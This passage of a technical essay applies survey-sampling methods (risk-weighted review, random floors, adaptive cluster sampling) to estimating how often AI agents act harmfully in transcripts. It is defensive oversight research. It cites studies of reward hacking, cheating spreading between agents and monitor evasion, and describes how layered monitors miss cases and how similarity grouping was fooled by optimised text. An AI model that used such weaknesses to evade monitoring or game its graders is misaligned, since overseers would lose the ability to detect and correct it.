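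The 5,000 other reviews cover 0.25% of the remaining 1.98 million windows. With 20 harmful windows among them, reviewers have about a 5% chance of finding any. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/5,000 on the rate of harmful windows, or about 1,190 windows. A uniform sample of 20,000 with no harmful windows would have given an upper bound of 300 for the whole collection.

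Other splits give quite different results:

| Reviews in the top 1% | Reviews elsewhere | Episodes found on average | Upper bound on harmful windows elsewhere, if none found there | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 16.0 | None | No estimate |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 16.0 | 1,190 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.6 | 590 | 63 |
| 3,300 | 16,700 | 9.7 | 360 | 52 |

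A uniform check estimates the number of harmful windows with a standard error of about 100, meaning the estimate is typically off by about as much as the true number, which is 100. The team that spends 15,000 reviews on the top 1% finds 16 times as many episodes as a uniform check, but its estimate of the total is only about a tenth more precise, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 99%, which it hardly reads.

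Moving another 5,000 reviews out of the top 1% halves the upper bound and reduces the number of episodes found by less than 0.5. The loss is small because one harmful window is enough to reveal an episode, so reading three-quarters of the top windows is largely redundant.

The last row is close to the best split for estimating the total. When harm is rare, the standard error is smallest if sampling rates are proportional to the square root of prevalence. Harmful windows are about 400 times as common in the top 1% as elsewhere, so the team should read the top windows at about 20 times the rate it reads the others. Sampling in direct proportion to risk would raise that to 400 times and use 80% of the budget on the top 1%. If a team wants an estimate and its scores are accurate probabilities of harm, a γ of about one-half is therefore a better starting point than 1.

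The team can do even better by spacing out its reviews in the top 1%. If it reads every fifth window of each transcript from a random starting point, skipping windows outside the top 1%, it finds all 16 episodes with about 4,000 reviews and has 16,000 left for the rest of the collection. If the team finds nothing harmful there, the upper bound would fall to about 370. But this plan relies on reviewers recognising an episode from a single window. If the harmful actions in the top 1% each took up only one window, the team would find a fifth of them.

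### When one finding dominates the estimate

With the 15,000/5,000 split, each harmful window found in the top 1% adds 1.33 to the estimated total, while each one found in the rest adds 396. In about 95% of samples, reviewers find no harmful windows in the rest, and the estimate is close to 80. In most of the other samples they find one there, and the estimate jumps to about 476. The estimates average out to the true total of 100, but hardly any single sample gives an estimate near it.

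An increase in the estimate from 80 to 476 because of one hit in the lower-scored part would not show that harm had risen sixfold. One hit in 5,000 reviews is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from about 10 to 2,200 harmful windows in that part. It would be more informative to report the two results separately, with an estimate of about 80 for the top 1% and this wide interval for everything else. The hit may also be a labelling mistake, in which case that single error added 396 harmful windows to the estimated total.

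On such days, Pinterest repeatedly resamples the day's data to see whether the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted items. When a change triggers an alert, the system relabels the same items, and policy experts check the most influential violations before anyone accepts that the change is real. If popular items appear as violations day after day, the experts also work out whether the cause is an ambiguous policy, a new kind of abuse or a false detection.

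A more basic protection is to avoid tiny inclusion probabilities. If a team chooses some of the windows it reviews uniformly at random from the whole collection, every window has a minimum chance of selection, which limits how much any one finding can add to the estimated total. With 5,000 such reviews and two million windows, the minimum chance is 1 in 400, so no finding can add more than 400. Doubling the minimum chance halves this limit. The random reviews use up part of the budget, but the estimate remains unbiased.

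Capping the weights instead requires no extra reviews. If no finding may add more than 100 to the estimate, a hit in the lower-scored part would bring it to 180 rather than 476. But the average over many samples would fall from 100 to 85, because the rare large values were making up for the samples that missed this harm. The cap therefore makes estimates steadier but too low on average, which is the more dangerous direction for an oversight team. The team should at least choose the cap before seeing any results and publish the uncapped figure too, so that it can't use the cap to hide an alarming estimate.

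### OpenAI's layers and the case for a random floor

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company uses to monitor its internal traffic. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it generates each token. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The system is meant to let staff intervene before an incident escalates.

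If each layer passed on only what it flagged, this would be a version of reading the top scores. Anything the probes missed would never reach the reviewer, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the later layers how much was missed. Also passing on a random share of the unflagged activity would solve both problems. If that share were 5%, each harmful case found in it would represent 20 in the unflagged traffic, compared with 396 in the running example.

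In the running example, a 5% floor would cover 99,000 of the lower-scored windows, about five times the team's entire budget. Reviewers would see one harmful window among them on average, and if they found none, the bound would fall from 1,190 to 60. Few companies could have people read that many windows, so a floor this high is realistic only when another model does the reading.

This also limits what OpenAI could learn from a random share. If a model reviewer checked that share, OpenAI could estimate how much harm the probes missed that the reviewer recognises. It could estimate how much harm both missed only if people or a more accurate system also read some of what the reviewer cleared. The inclusion probabilities would multiply with each layer. If two layers in a row each passed on a random 5% of what they had not flagged, a case that both missed would have a 0.25% chance of reaching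 the next check, and finding it there would again add about 400 to the estimate. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the system, and these could fill the gap if they sample at random from all traffic, including what every layer cleared.

A random share becomes more important when a company uses monitoring to track how its models behave over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches to measuring alignment: monitoring during training and deployment, fixed evaluations, and adversarial audits. The count of flagged cases can rise because agents are behaving worse or because the company installed a more sensitive probe. If the company weights each finding to account for its chance of being selected for review, and the same reviewers judge findings by the same standard, a new probe changes the precision of the estimated rate but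 doesn't bias it.

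## How does adaptive cluster sampling work?

Uniform and risk-weighted checks set each window's chance of review before anyone starts reading. Adaptive sampling lets the findings change what reviewers read next. A biologist who finds a rare plant will usually search the ground around it, because rare plants tend to grow in patches. Thompson turned this habit into a formal design with unbiased estimates in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1989; published in a statistics journal in 1990). Ecologists have used the design to survey waterfowl, seaweed, shellfish and forests. No published study appears to have applied it to agent transcripts, so the transcript figures in this section are illustrative calculations.

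### From one hit to a whole network

The design requires a condition and a neighbourhood. The condition defines what counts as a find, such as at least one plant in a square of ground. The neighbourhood is the set of units that surveyors also check after a find, such as the four squares that share a side with the first one. Neighbourhoods must be mutual, so if B is a neighbour of A, A is a neighbour of B.

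Surveyors start with a random sample. They check the neighbourhood of every unit that meets the condition, then the neighbourhood of any new unit that meets it, and stop when no new unit does. The grid below shows the number of plants in each of 25 squares.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
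| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the initial sample includes C3, which has two plants. The surveyors check B3, D3, C2 and C4, and find a plant in C2. They then check B2, C1 and D2, and find three plants in B2. The last two neighbours, A2 and B1, are empty, so they stop after ten squares.

B2, C2 and C3 form a network because starting from any one of them leads to all three. The seven empty squares around them are edge units. If the initial sample had included C4 instead of C3, the surveyors would have found it empty and moved on, even though there are plants in the next square. A5 is a network of one square, and the calculations treat every empty square as a network of one too.

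Windows in a transcript form a line, so the simplest neighbourhood is the window before and the window after. (A neighbourhood could also include windows from other transcripts if harm tends to spread between them.) Suppose a harmful episode fills windows 81 to 85 and the initial sample includes window 83. Reviewers read 82 and 84, then 81 and 85, then 80 and 86, and stop there because those last two are harmless. With six extra reviews, they have read the whole episode and a window of context on each side.

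In the running example, a random 1% sample of windows has a 0.049 chance of reaching each episode and a 0.63 chance of finding at least one. Expansion doesn't change either probability, because reviewers read the extra windows only after finding a harmful one. From those extra windows, they can see how the episode began and how far the agent got. On average, reviewers see 4.9 harmful windows instead of one, and expansion adds about six reviews to the original 20,000.

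### Why the plain average goes wrong

Expansion over-represents harmful windows in the sample, because every hit brings in its neighbours. If the team divided the number of harmful windows by the number it had read, it would get an average of 4.9 in about 20,006, or 0.024%. That is almost five times the true prevalence of 0.005%.

Another natural calculation, which gives too low an estimate, is to average each window in the initial sample with all the windows reviewers read because of it, and then average the results. A harmful starting window leads to seven windows, five of them harmful, so it counts as 0.71 instead of 1. A harmless starting window still counts as 0, so the estimate is about 29% too low. Thompson explains in a companion paper on designs with primary and secondary units that surveyors who find a high value keep going until they reach low ones, but don't look for high values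 to balance a low one.

The simplest way to avoid bias is to base the estimate on the initial sample alone. To also use the units added later, the team needs an estimator that accounts for how each unit entered the sample.

### Thompson's two estimators

The Hansen-Hurwitz and Horvitz-Thompson estimators divide each finding by its chance of selection, but some of these chances are unknown in an adaptive design. An edge unit can enter the sample through any network it touches, and surveyors may have found only one. Thompson therefore modified both estimators so that a unit that fails the condition counts only if it was in the initial sample.

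The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator replaces the value of each unit in the initial sample with the average of its network, then averages the results:

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ (mean of the network that contains initial unit k)

Here n is the size of the initial sample. If two initial units fall in the same network, its mean counts twice.

The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts each network only once and divides its total by the chance that the initial sample hits it. For a network of m units in a population of N, that chance is:

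α = 1 − C(N − m, n)/C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b units from a, so the fraction is the share of possible initial samples that miss the network. If a team reads two random windows from a 200-window transcript, its chance of reaching a 5-window episode is 1 − C(195, 2)/C(200, 2), or 0.049. To estimate the population mean, the team divides the total for each network in its initial sample by that network's α, adds the results, and divides the sum by N.

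Thompson demonstrates both estimators on five units in a row with values of 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1,000. A unit meets the condition if its value is at least 5, and the initial sample has two units. The 10 and the 1,000 form a network, with the 2 as its edge unit. If the initial sample contains the 1 and the 1,000, surveyors then observe the 10 and the 2. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is the average of 1 and the network's mean of 505, which is 253. Seven of the ten possible initial samples include a unit from the network and four include the unit with a value of 1, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is (1/0.4 + 1,010/0.7)/5, or about 289. The true mean is 202.6.

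Both estimates can depend on the order in which a team reads, even when it ends up with the same information. Suppose the team has read the 2, the 10 and the 1,000. It could have started with any two of them. Starting with the 10 and the 1,000 gives a Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of 505, while either of the other pairs gives 253.5. The Rao-Blackwell method, a general technique for improving estimators, averages the estimate over every initial sample that would have led to the same final one, which gives 337.3 here. This keeps the estimate unbiased and never increases its variance.

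The table shows the standard errors in Thompson's example, calculated from his published variances.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Mean of the initial two units | 244 |
| Simple random sample of the same final size (3.1 units on average) | 156 |
| Modified Hansen-Hurwitz | 151 |
| Modified Hansen-Hurwitz with Rao-Blackwell | 137 |
| Modified Horvitz-Thompson | 132 |
| Modified Horvitz-Thompson with Rao-Blackwell | 132 |

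An oversight team would gain little from the Rao-Blackwell step. It leaves the Horvitz-Thompson estimate unchanged when every edge unit has a value of zero, as harmless windows do. It can improve the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate, but mainly when several initial units fall in the same network, which rarely happens when a team reads 1% of windows.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator was also the more efficient of the two in a large set of simulations in *A response surface approach to assessing the relative efficiency* (Turk, 2003). But its advantage varied widely between populations, and some of its most precise estimates required a very large final sample.

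### When the extra reading improves an estimate

Surveyors could have spent their extra effort on a larger random sample, so an adaptive design has to do better than that. Thompson shows that the comparison depends on how much values vary within networks. Let w be the share of the population's total variance that lies within networks. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator averages each network and so removes this share. If the sample is a small part of the population, the estimator's variance is about (1 − w)σ²/n₁, where σ² is the population variance and n₁ is the initial sample size. A simple random sample as large as the average final sample, n₂, has a variance of about σ²/n₂. The adaptive design is therefore more precise when:

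w > 1 − n₁/n₂

If expansion makes the sample 10% larger, at least 9% of the variance has to lie within networks, and if it doubles the sample, at least 50% does.

Thompson calculated the variances for three artificial populations, each on a grid of 400 squares. The last two columns show the variance of each adaptive estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same final size, so a value below 1 means the adaptive estimate is more precise.

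| Population | Initial squares | Final squares (average) | Hansen-Hurwitz | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 objects in 21 squares | 10 | 18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| | 100 | 131 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 189 objects in 9 squares | 10 | 12 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| | 100 | 113 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| The same 21 squares, scored only as occupied or empty | 10 | 18 | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| | 100 | 131 | 1.46 | 0.48 |

The formula explains the differences in the Hansen-Hurwitz column. Thompson's figures imply that about 48% of the variance in the 21-square population lies within networks. With ten initial squares, the design needs 45% to beat random sampling, so it does only slightly better. In the 9-square population, the share is about 72% and the design needs only 20%. One square in that population holds 82 objects, and its neighbours hold one or two each. A surveyor who starts from a neighbour finds the 82 objects,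 which a simple random sample would probably miss.

Drawing on the literature, Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011) give similar advice in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*. They recommend that the final sample not be much larger than the initial one and that networks be small. Surveyors can achieve both by setting a strict condition for sampling a unit's neighbours and defining the neighbourhood narrowly.

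### The limit for yes-or-no judgements

The last population in the table is the closest to transcript review, because reviewers often judge a window only as harmful or harmless. If harmful windows have the value 1 and harmless ones 0, every window in a harmful network has the value 1, and so does the network's average. Replacing a harmful window's value with its network's average therefore changes nothing, and the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is the share of harmful windows in the initial sample. The extra reading adds no precision. In the formula, w is zero, so a random sample of the same final size is always at least as good.

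The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a partial exception. It counts a network once however many initial units hit it, which removes the variation caused by repeated hits, but repeated hits are common only in large samples. In Thompson's yes-or-no population, the estimator matched simple random sampling when the initial sample was 50 of the 400 squares and the final sample was 76, about a fifth. Few oversight teams could read that share of their transcripts. In the running example, with 1% of windows in the initial sample, the estimator lowers the standard error of the estimated number of harmful windows from 99.5 to 98.5. Even with 10% in the initial sample, it would lower the standard error by only about a tenth.

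Scoring severity instead would make expansion much more useful. Suppose each episode in the running example has four windows with a severity of 1, where the agent prepares an attack, and one with a severity of 16, where it carries the attack out. The total severity in the collection is 400. An estimate from the initial sample alone has a standard error of about 720, because it depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the worst windows. With expansion, finding any window of an episode leads reviewers to the rest, and the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator uses the episode's average severity of 4. This reduces the standard error to about 400 and takes six extra reviews, but a standard error as large as the total is still poor. The result also depends on the severity scale, which the team has to choose and reviewers have to apply consistently.

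Expansion also lets reviewers estimate the number of episodes in the collection. A random sample is more likely to hit long episodes than short ones, and reviewers can't tell from a single window whether an episode lasted one window or fifty. Once they know its length, they can calculate its chance of being found and count it as one divided by that chance. If the initial sample includes 1% of windows, a one-window episode represents 100 episodes of that length, a 5-window episode about 20, and a 50-window episode about 2.5.

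### What the estimators leave out

Meeden and Qureshi (2024), in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*, object that surveyors choose this design because they believe their target is rare, but the standard estimator doesn't use that belief. The estimate is zero when a sample contains no finds, so for estimates to be correct on average, they have to be too high in many of the other samples. In the running example, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is zero harmful windows in 37% of samples and at least 100 in all the others.

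Meeden and Qureshi's alternative starts from a probability distribution that favours small numbers of occupied units, with an average of about 4 in a population of 400. It updates this distribution using the number of hits in the initial sample, then multiplies the estimated number of occupied units by the average of all the values found. Its average error was smaller than the standard estimator's on all twelve populations they tested, six of which they had used to develop it. One population was a series of 500 monthly sunspot figures, where each month's neighbours were the months before and after, much like windows in a transcript. The true total was 434, and the average error was 159, compared with 218 for the standard estimator, but the new estimates were 30% too low on average.

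These comparisons leave out every sample with fewer than three occupied units, because Meeden and Qureshi think such samples can't give sensible estimates without further information. An oversight team will often have such a sample. The method also gains little from expansion when judgements are yes-or-no, because every value found is 1 and the extra windows only set a minimum for the estimate. In the running example, the method with its default settings would estimate about 100 harmful windows after a sample with no hits and about 200 after one hit. Its average estimate would be roughly twice the true number. A team could choose a better starting distribution, but only if it already had a good idea of how rare harm was.

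### Keeping the sample size under control

Surveyors can't know in advance how many units they will have to check. In one of Thompson's examples, a sample of 10 squares grows to 45. Edge units add work without contributing to the estimate, although they may be quicker to check if surveyors only need to see whether they are empty.

In the running example, the uncertainty is minor. If the team holds back 30 of its 20,000 reviews, it can follow up five episodes, and the chance of finding more than five is less than 1 in 1,000. But in a real collection, a single transcript in which the agent misbehaves throughout could require 200 reviews. If the condition for expansion is too loose, harmless activity could also trigger it repeatedly.

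A team can limit expansion by stopping after a fixed number of rounds, but it may then see only part of a network and no longer know the chance of finding it. Panahbehagh (2016), in *Adaptive rectangular sampling*, notes that earlier designs of this kind used a biased estimator. He proposes reading everything within a fixed distance of each hit in the initial sample, then stopping even if the outermost units meet the condition. In a transcript, a distance of four windows would add eight reviews per hit, enough to recover any 5-window episode in full.

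To weight a unit in this design, surveyors need to know how many units within that distance meet the condition, because finding any of them would have brought it into the sample. If they haven't read all the units within that distance, they can either check the rest or estimate the number, though estimating introduces some bias. In Panahbehagh's simulations on a real population of ducks, the design was always more efficient than conventional two-stage sampling, and sometimes more than eight times as efficient. On an artificial population that was neither rare nor clustered, it was only 0.45 to 0.85 times as efficient. The duck counts varied enormously between squares, so a team with yes-or-no judgements probably won't see similar gains.

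Another approach is to divide the population into primary units, such as transcripts, and divide those into secondary units, such as windows. Surveyors can then stop expanding at the boundary of a primary unit. They can also review the whole primary unit after a single hit, which Brown and colleagues call complete allocation. Brown and colleagues describe a survey of the Castle Hill buttercup, one of New Zealand's rarest plants, on a site with 12 areas of 25 plots each. Surveyors checked three plots in each area, found buttercups in three areas and then searched the rest of those three, checking 102 plots in total.

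Complete allocation suits transcripts well. If the team in the running example reads two windows from every transcript, it will find about one harmful transcript on average. Reading that transcript's other 198 windows would use about 1% of the team's budget. Reviewers would see everything that led up to the harm and could find other episodes in the same run. With yes-or-no judgements, this helps the team find and understand harm but doesn't improve its estimate of how common harm is.

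Drawing two windows from every transcript also gives a stratified sample, with each transcript as a stratum. *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) extends both estimators to such samples. The calculations are harder when a network crosses strata, because a hit in one stratum can then add units from another. Networks can't cross strata if every neighbourhood stays within one transcript.

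The initial sample can also be systematic. Thompson's companion paper treats all the units reached from one starting point as a single primary unit, so one starting point gives no unbiased estimate of the variance. The team could estimate the variance with the same budget by reading every 200th window from two random starting points instead of every 100th window from one.

### Inverse sampling and the buttercup simulations

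Ordinary inverse sampling continues until surveyors have found a set number of rare units. *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy* (Salehi and Smith, 2021) reverses this rule so that surveyors leave unpromising areas quickly. They check k random plots in each area and move on if all are empty. Otherwise, they keep drawing random plots from that area until they have seen k empty ones. Because the extra plots are also random, the surveyors don't need to define neighbourhoods.

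In one buttercup area with k = 3, two of the first three plots were occupied, and surveyors needed seven more plots to reach three empty ones. By then, seven of the ten plots they had seen were occupied. Surveyors always stop at an empty plot, so the simple version of the estimator leaves out the last one. This gives an estimated share of 7/9, or about 19 of the 25 plots, when 14 were actually occupied.

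Salehi and Smith compared this inverse design with two-stage adaptive cluster sampling in simulations that used the number of plants in each of the site's 300 plots, 49 of which had buttercups. Compared with simple random samples of the same size, the inverse design was 1.6 times as efficient with about 31 plots and 3 times as efficient with about 123. The best adaptive cluster estimator was only 0.86 times as efficient with 43 plots but 8.6 times as efficient with 116, and it overtook the inverse design between 70 and 90 plots. Adaptive cluster sampling was therefore the better choice only if surveyors could cover about a quarter of the site or more.

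For yes-or-no data, Salehi and Smith constructed a separate population of 300 plots with two large clusters. Adaptive cluster sampling did worse than conventional two-stage sampling at every sample size. Its efficiency was between 0.77 and 0.84 with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and between 0.51 and 0.71 with Hansen-Hurwitz. The efficiency of the inverse design rose from 1.11 to 2.46 as the sample grew. Part of the difference arose because only plots that shared a side counted as neighbours, which broke the two clusters into many smaller networks.

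The inverse design's success wouldn't carry over to short episodes in long transcripts. It draws more random units from a promising area, so occupied units have to make up a good part of that area. In the running example, a reviewer who has just found a harmful window would draw another at random from the remaining 198, of which only four are harmful. The next window has a 98% chance of being harmless, in which case the reviewer moves on. Over the whole collection, the design would find only about 2% more harmful windows than reading two per transcript. It would be more useful for harms that run through much of a transcript, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal for hours.

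## Do harmful actions cluster, and what counts as a neighbour in a transcript?

An adaptive design needs a rule for which transcripts to read after reviewers find a harmful action. In a plant survey, the adjacent squares are an easy choice because plants drop their seeds nearby. Transcripts have no physical layout, but two can be neighbours because they come from the same user, carry out the same task or contain similar text. Each definition would send reviewers to different transcripts. Reading neighbours finds more harm than reading at random only if harm is more common among them than elsewhere, so the choice of definition depends on how harmful actions cluster.

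### Candidate neighbourhoods

Within a run, the neighbours of a harmful window can be just the adjacent windows or everything in the run, including the work of every sub-agent the main agent launched. To find neighbours in other runs, a team has to link transcripts by a shared feature, such as a task template (standard instructions that a company reuses with different details).

| Neighbours of a harmful unit | Why harm might be common there | Main difficulty |
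|---|---|---|
| Adjacent windows | An attack can take several steps | Leads to nothing beyond the episode |
| Other agents in the same run | Agents pass instructions and results to each other | Sub-agent logs may be missing |
| Same task template | Every run meets the same faulty test or tempting shortcut | A popular template can cover thousands of runs |
| Same user | The same standing instructions and permissions apply | One heavy user can exhaust the budget |
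| Same tool | The same security gap is open to every agent | Common tools appear in almost every transcript |
| Same model version | The same flaw from training is present | The group may be the whole collection |
| Similar content | Related requests may belong to one campaign | The result depends on how software measures similarity |
| Agents that read each other's work | Agents copy what they see | The team needs a record of who read what |

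Broad neighbourhoods quickly exceed the review budget. If half the transcripts in the running example came from one model version, reading every fifth window of that half would take 200,000 reviews, ten times the budget. A team can narrow the neighbourhood by requiring two links, such as the same template and model version.

### Why the rule must be mutual and fixed in advance

*Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) sets out two properties of networks that Thompson's estimators rely on: selecting any unit brings in its entire network, and no two networks overlap. Neither is guaranteed if links run in only one direction.

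Suppose a team reads the same user's next ten transcripts whenever it finds a harmful one. Finding harm in the user's 50th transcript would lead the team to the 55th, but finding harm in the 55th wouldn't lead it back to the 50th. To calculate the 55th transcript's chance of entering the sample, the team needs to know whether any of the previous ten are harmful, and it hasn't read them. When links run both ways, the same problem affects edge units, the harmless transcripts read only because a neighbour was harmful, as *Snowball sampling from graphs* (2020) describes. The estimators can largely ignore those. With one-way links, harmful transcripts have unknown probabilities too, and the estimators need those probabilities.

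Rules based on similarity can also fail to be mutual. If reviewers read the ten transcripts most similar to each hit, an unusual transcript may have a routine one among its ten, but the routine one may have hundreds of closer matches, so reviewers who start from it won't reach the unusual one. A fixed cut-off, such as every transcript with a similarity score above 0.8, is mutual. Grouping transcripts by shared template, user or run is also mutual, and it lets the team calculate how much reviewing a group will take before expanding into it.

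Investigators seldom follow such rules. Someone who finds an agent copying passwords might notice an odd file name, search every transcript for it, then look up who created the file. This can be an excellent way to catch incidents. But nobody knows how likely the investigator would have been to reach the same transcripts from a different starting point, so the team can't weight those transcripts in an estimate of prevalence. It can still estimate prevalence from the initial random sample alone and list everything else separately as incidents, provided it finishes the random sample even after finding a promising lead. If a hunch proves useful, the team can also make it a fixed rule for the next sample.

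### Clustering within a run

No published study appears to have measured how often the window next to a harmful one is also harmful, so the five-window episodes in the running example are an assumption. The closest evidence is mostly about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by exploiting how its work is graded. Reward hacking is common enough to count in experiments, but rarer harms such as data theft may cluster differently.

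The most direct evidence that harmful actions cluster comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), in which models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and the answer in a hidden file. Each of three models did this 20 times. A model often took several games to find and use the file, but once it had cheated, it almost always cheated again. It may have become more willing to cheat, or it may have learned where the file was. Either way, the rest of a run is worth reading after finding one instance of cheating.

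This carry-over can depend on the agent keeping its memory. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Some agents also saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When these agents began a new problem in the same conversation, with no cheats visible, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This suggests that after finding a harmful action, reviewers should search the rest of the conversation before the transcripts of the chain of agents that inherited its notes.

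A single run can also contain separate kinds of cheating. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), human annotators divided 314 transcripts with reward hacking into 419 episodes, and 80 of the transcripts had more than one. They counted repeated attempts by the same route as one episode, so the episodes within a transcript are distinct exploits. By this count, a reviewer who finds one exploit and reads the rest of the transcript has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding another. The researchers chose these transcripts from a much larger collection, partly because their records were complete, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

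The first attempt in that collection usually came after legitimate work, at a median of 60% of the way through the run. A neighbourhood that covers the whole transcript would include a second exploit far from the first, but a neighbourhood of one or two windows would miss it.

Only one of these studies looks at consecutive steps, and it doesn't measure harm. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines tool calls that depart from the usual way of completing a task. After one such call, the next was more likely to depart too, even after adjusting for some runs being more erratic than others. The increase was about 25 percentage points in runs that eventually failed and 21 in runs that succeeded. Harmful actions may cluster in a similar way, but an agent that strays from the usual approach is quite different from one that deliberately sends out private data in a single command.

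### Clustering across runs

Across runs, the rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task, because an agent can exploit a flaw only where one exists. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an automatic check flagged most runs on one task for reward hacking, while no agent hacked on another task, based on competition mathematics. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward-hacking rates from 16.3% to 82.5%, depending on the type of task. Part of that gap comes from how reward hacking was defined. On the task with the lowest rate, agents often read the test answers, but the judges were told to count this only if it shaped the submitted solution.

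Harmful actions also cluster by model and by scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grading in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's defences caught every such attempt that the researchers identified. Of the GPT-5.5 failures that the researchers classified, reward hacking made up 57% with one scaffold and 24% with another. Grouping transcripts by model alone would mix runs from the two scaffolds.

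The main evidence from ordinary use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric. It called a case severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a second model then argued against every severe verdict. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from its own work. The 0.0% is rounded and means at most one session. With milder cases included, the rates were 14.7% and 0.7%.

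Harm was also concentrated within the public dataset. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* attributes 41 severe cases, almost half of the total, to a single user, while the next two users had six each. The first user's sessions contained explicit rules for reviewing code, which gave agents more rules to break, and agents can't evade review in a session that has none. Many severe cases also came from one scaffold, which told the main agent to coordinate the work and leave the coding to others.

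User, instructions and scaffold overlap here, so we can't tell from the counts which one would make the best neighbourhood. The user's 41 cases also don't guarantee a high rate. If they came from 100 sessions, reading the user's other sessions after finding one case would be very productive, but if they came from 2,000, the user's rate would be close to the dataset average.

Harm can also spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw code from six others, and planted one agent that always cheated. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. After finding a cheat in such a system, a team would probably benefit from reading the transcripts of agents that saw it while working on the same problem,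 but might find few further cheats by following those agents to their next problem. Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. In smaller teams, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Tools that search groups of transcripts

Two recent tools use grouping to find misconduct. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces one of them, Meerkat, which converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content and arranges similar transcripts into nested groups. An AI agent then searches this structure, compares transcripts, looks more closely at promising groups and scores every transcript.

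One test used misuse campaigns in which an attacker splits a harmful task into six innocent-looking requests. The researchers hid each set of six among about 20 or 100 times as many harmless transcripts. They measured average precision, which is 1 if all the harmful transcripts are at the top of the ranking and close to 0 if they are scattered through a long list. For biological misuse in the larger collections, Meerkat scored 0.142 with the model Qwen3.5. A monitor that read one transcript at a time scored 0.012, about as good as a random order, as expected, since no single request revealed the attack.

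The comparison provides little evidence about the value of grouping, though. An agent that searched the same collections without Meerkat's groups scored 0.138, well within the margin of error. For cyberattacks in the larger collections, this agent did much better than Meerkat when both used Qwen3.5 (0.456 against 0.098) but worse when both used GPT-5.4-mini (0.136 against 0.297). The main advantage on biological misuse seems to have come from considering many transcripts together.

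Meerkat also became less accurate as the amount of harmless material grew. With Qwen3.5, its score fell from 0.837 in the smaller collections to 0.098 in the larger ones for cyberattacks, and from 0.593 to 0.142 for biological misuse. Even the larger collections had only about 600 transcripts, 1% of them harmful, whereas the running example has 10,000, with 0.2% harmful. Accuracy held up better on a coding test where each cheat was visible in a single transcript, but those collections contained at most 100 transcripts.

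Stein and colleagues used Meerkat to examine real transcripts from 464 successful runs of CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They confirmed that the agent cheated in 16, often by looking up a published solution. They describe this as nearly four times as many examples as earlier audits found. One of those audits, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found four examples in a different set of runs. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much better Meerkat searches.

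The 16 cases were spread over 13 of the 40 challenges, so a team that found one and read every other run of the same challenge would usually have found no more. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, all nine confirmed cases came from just two tasks and one company's scaffold, which had supplied the agents with the answers. If a team had treated runs from the same scaffold as neighbours, any one of these cases would have led it to the other eight.

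Grouping by content is also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Stein and colleagues added text to the transcripts of a misuse campaign, optimised so that the software would no longer place them near each other, and Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01. The attack required access to the model that measured similarity, but it is still a reason not to rely on content alone when a team has records of users or templates, which are harder for an agent to alter.

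Hodoscope takes a different approach and compares groups that the team has already defined, such as several models on the same benchmark. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, have a language model summarise each action in general terms, so that searching for a function looks the same in any codebase. The software places the summaries on a two-dimensional map with similar actions close together. At each point on the map, it then calculates:

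difference = density of actions in this group − average density in the other groups

Reviewers start with actions where the difference is large, then choose others partly because they are far from those already read. They decide for themselves whether an unusual action is harmful. The researchers used this method to discover that agents on a coding benchmark called Commit0 could copy the original code from the project's history. After the organisers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

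Reviewers using Hodoscope reportedly read 6 to 23 times fewer actions before reaching the first confirmed case than reviewers using uniform random sampling.

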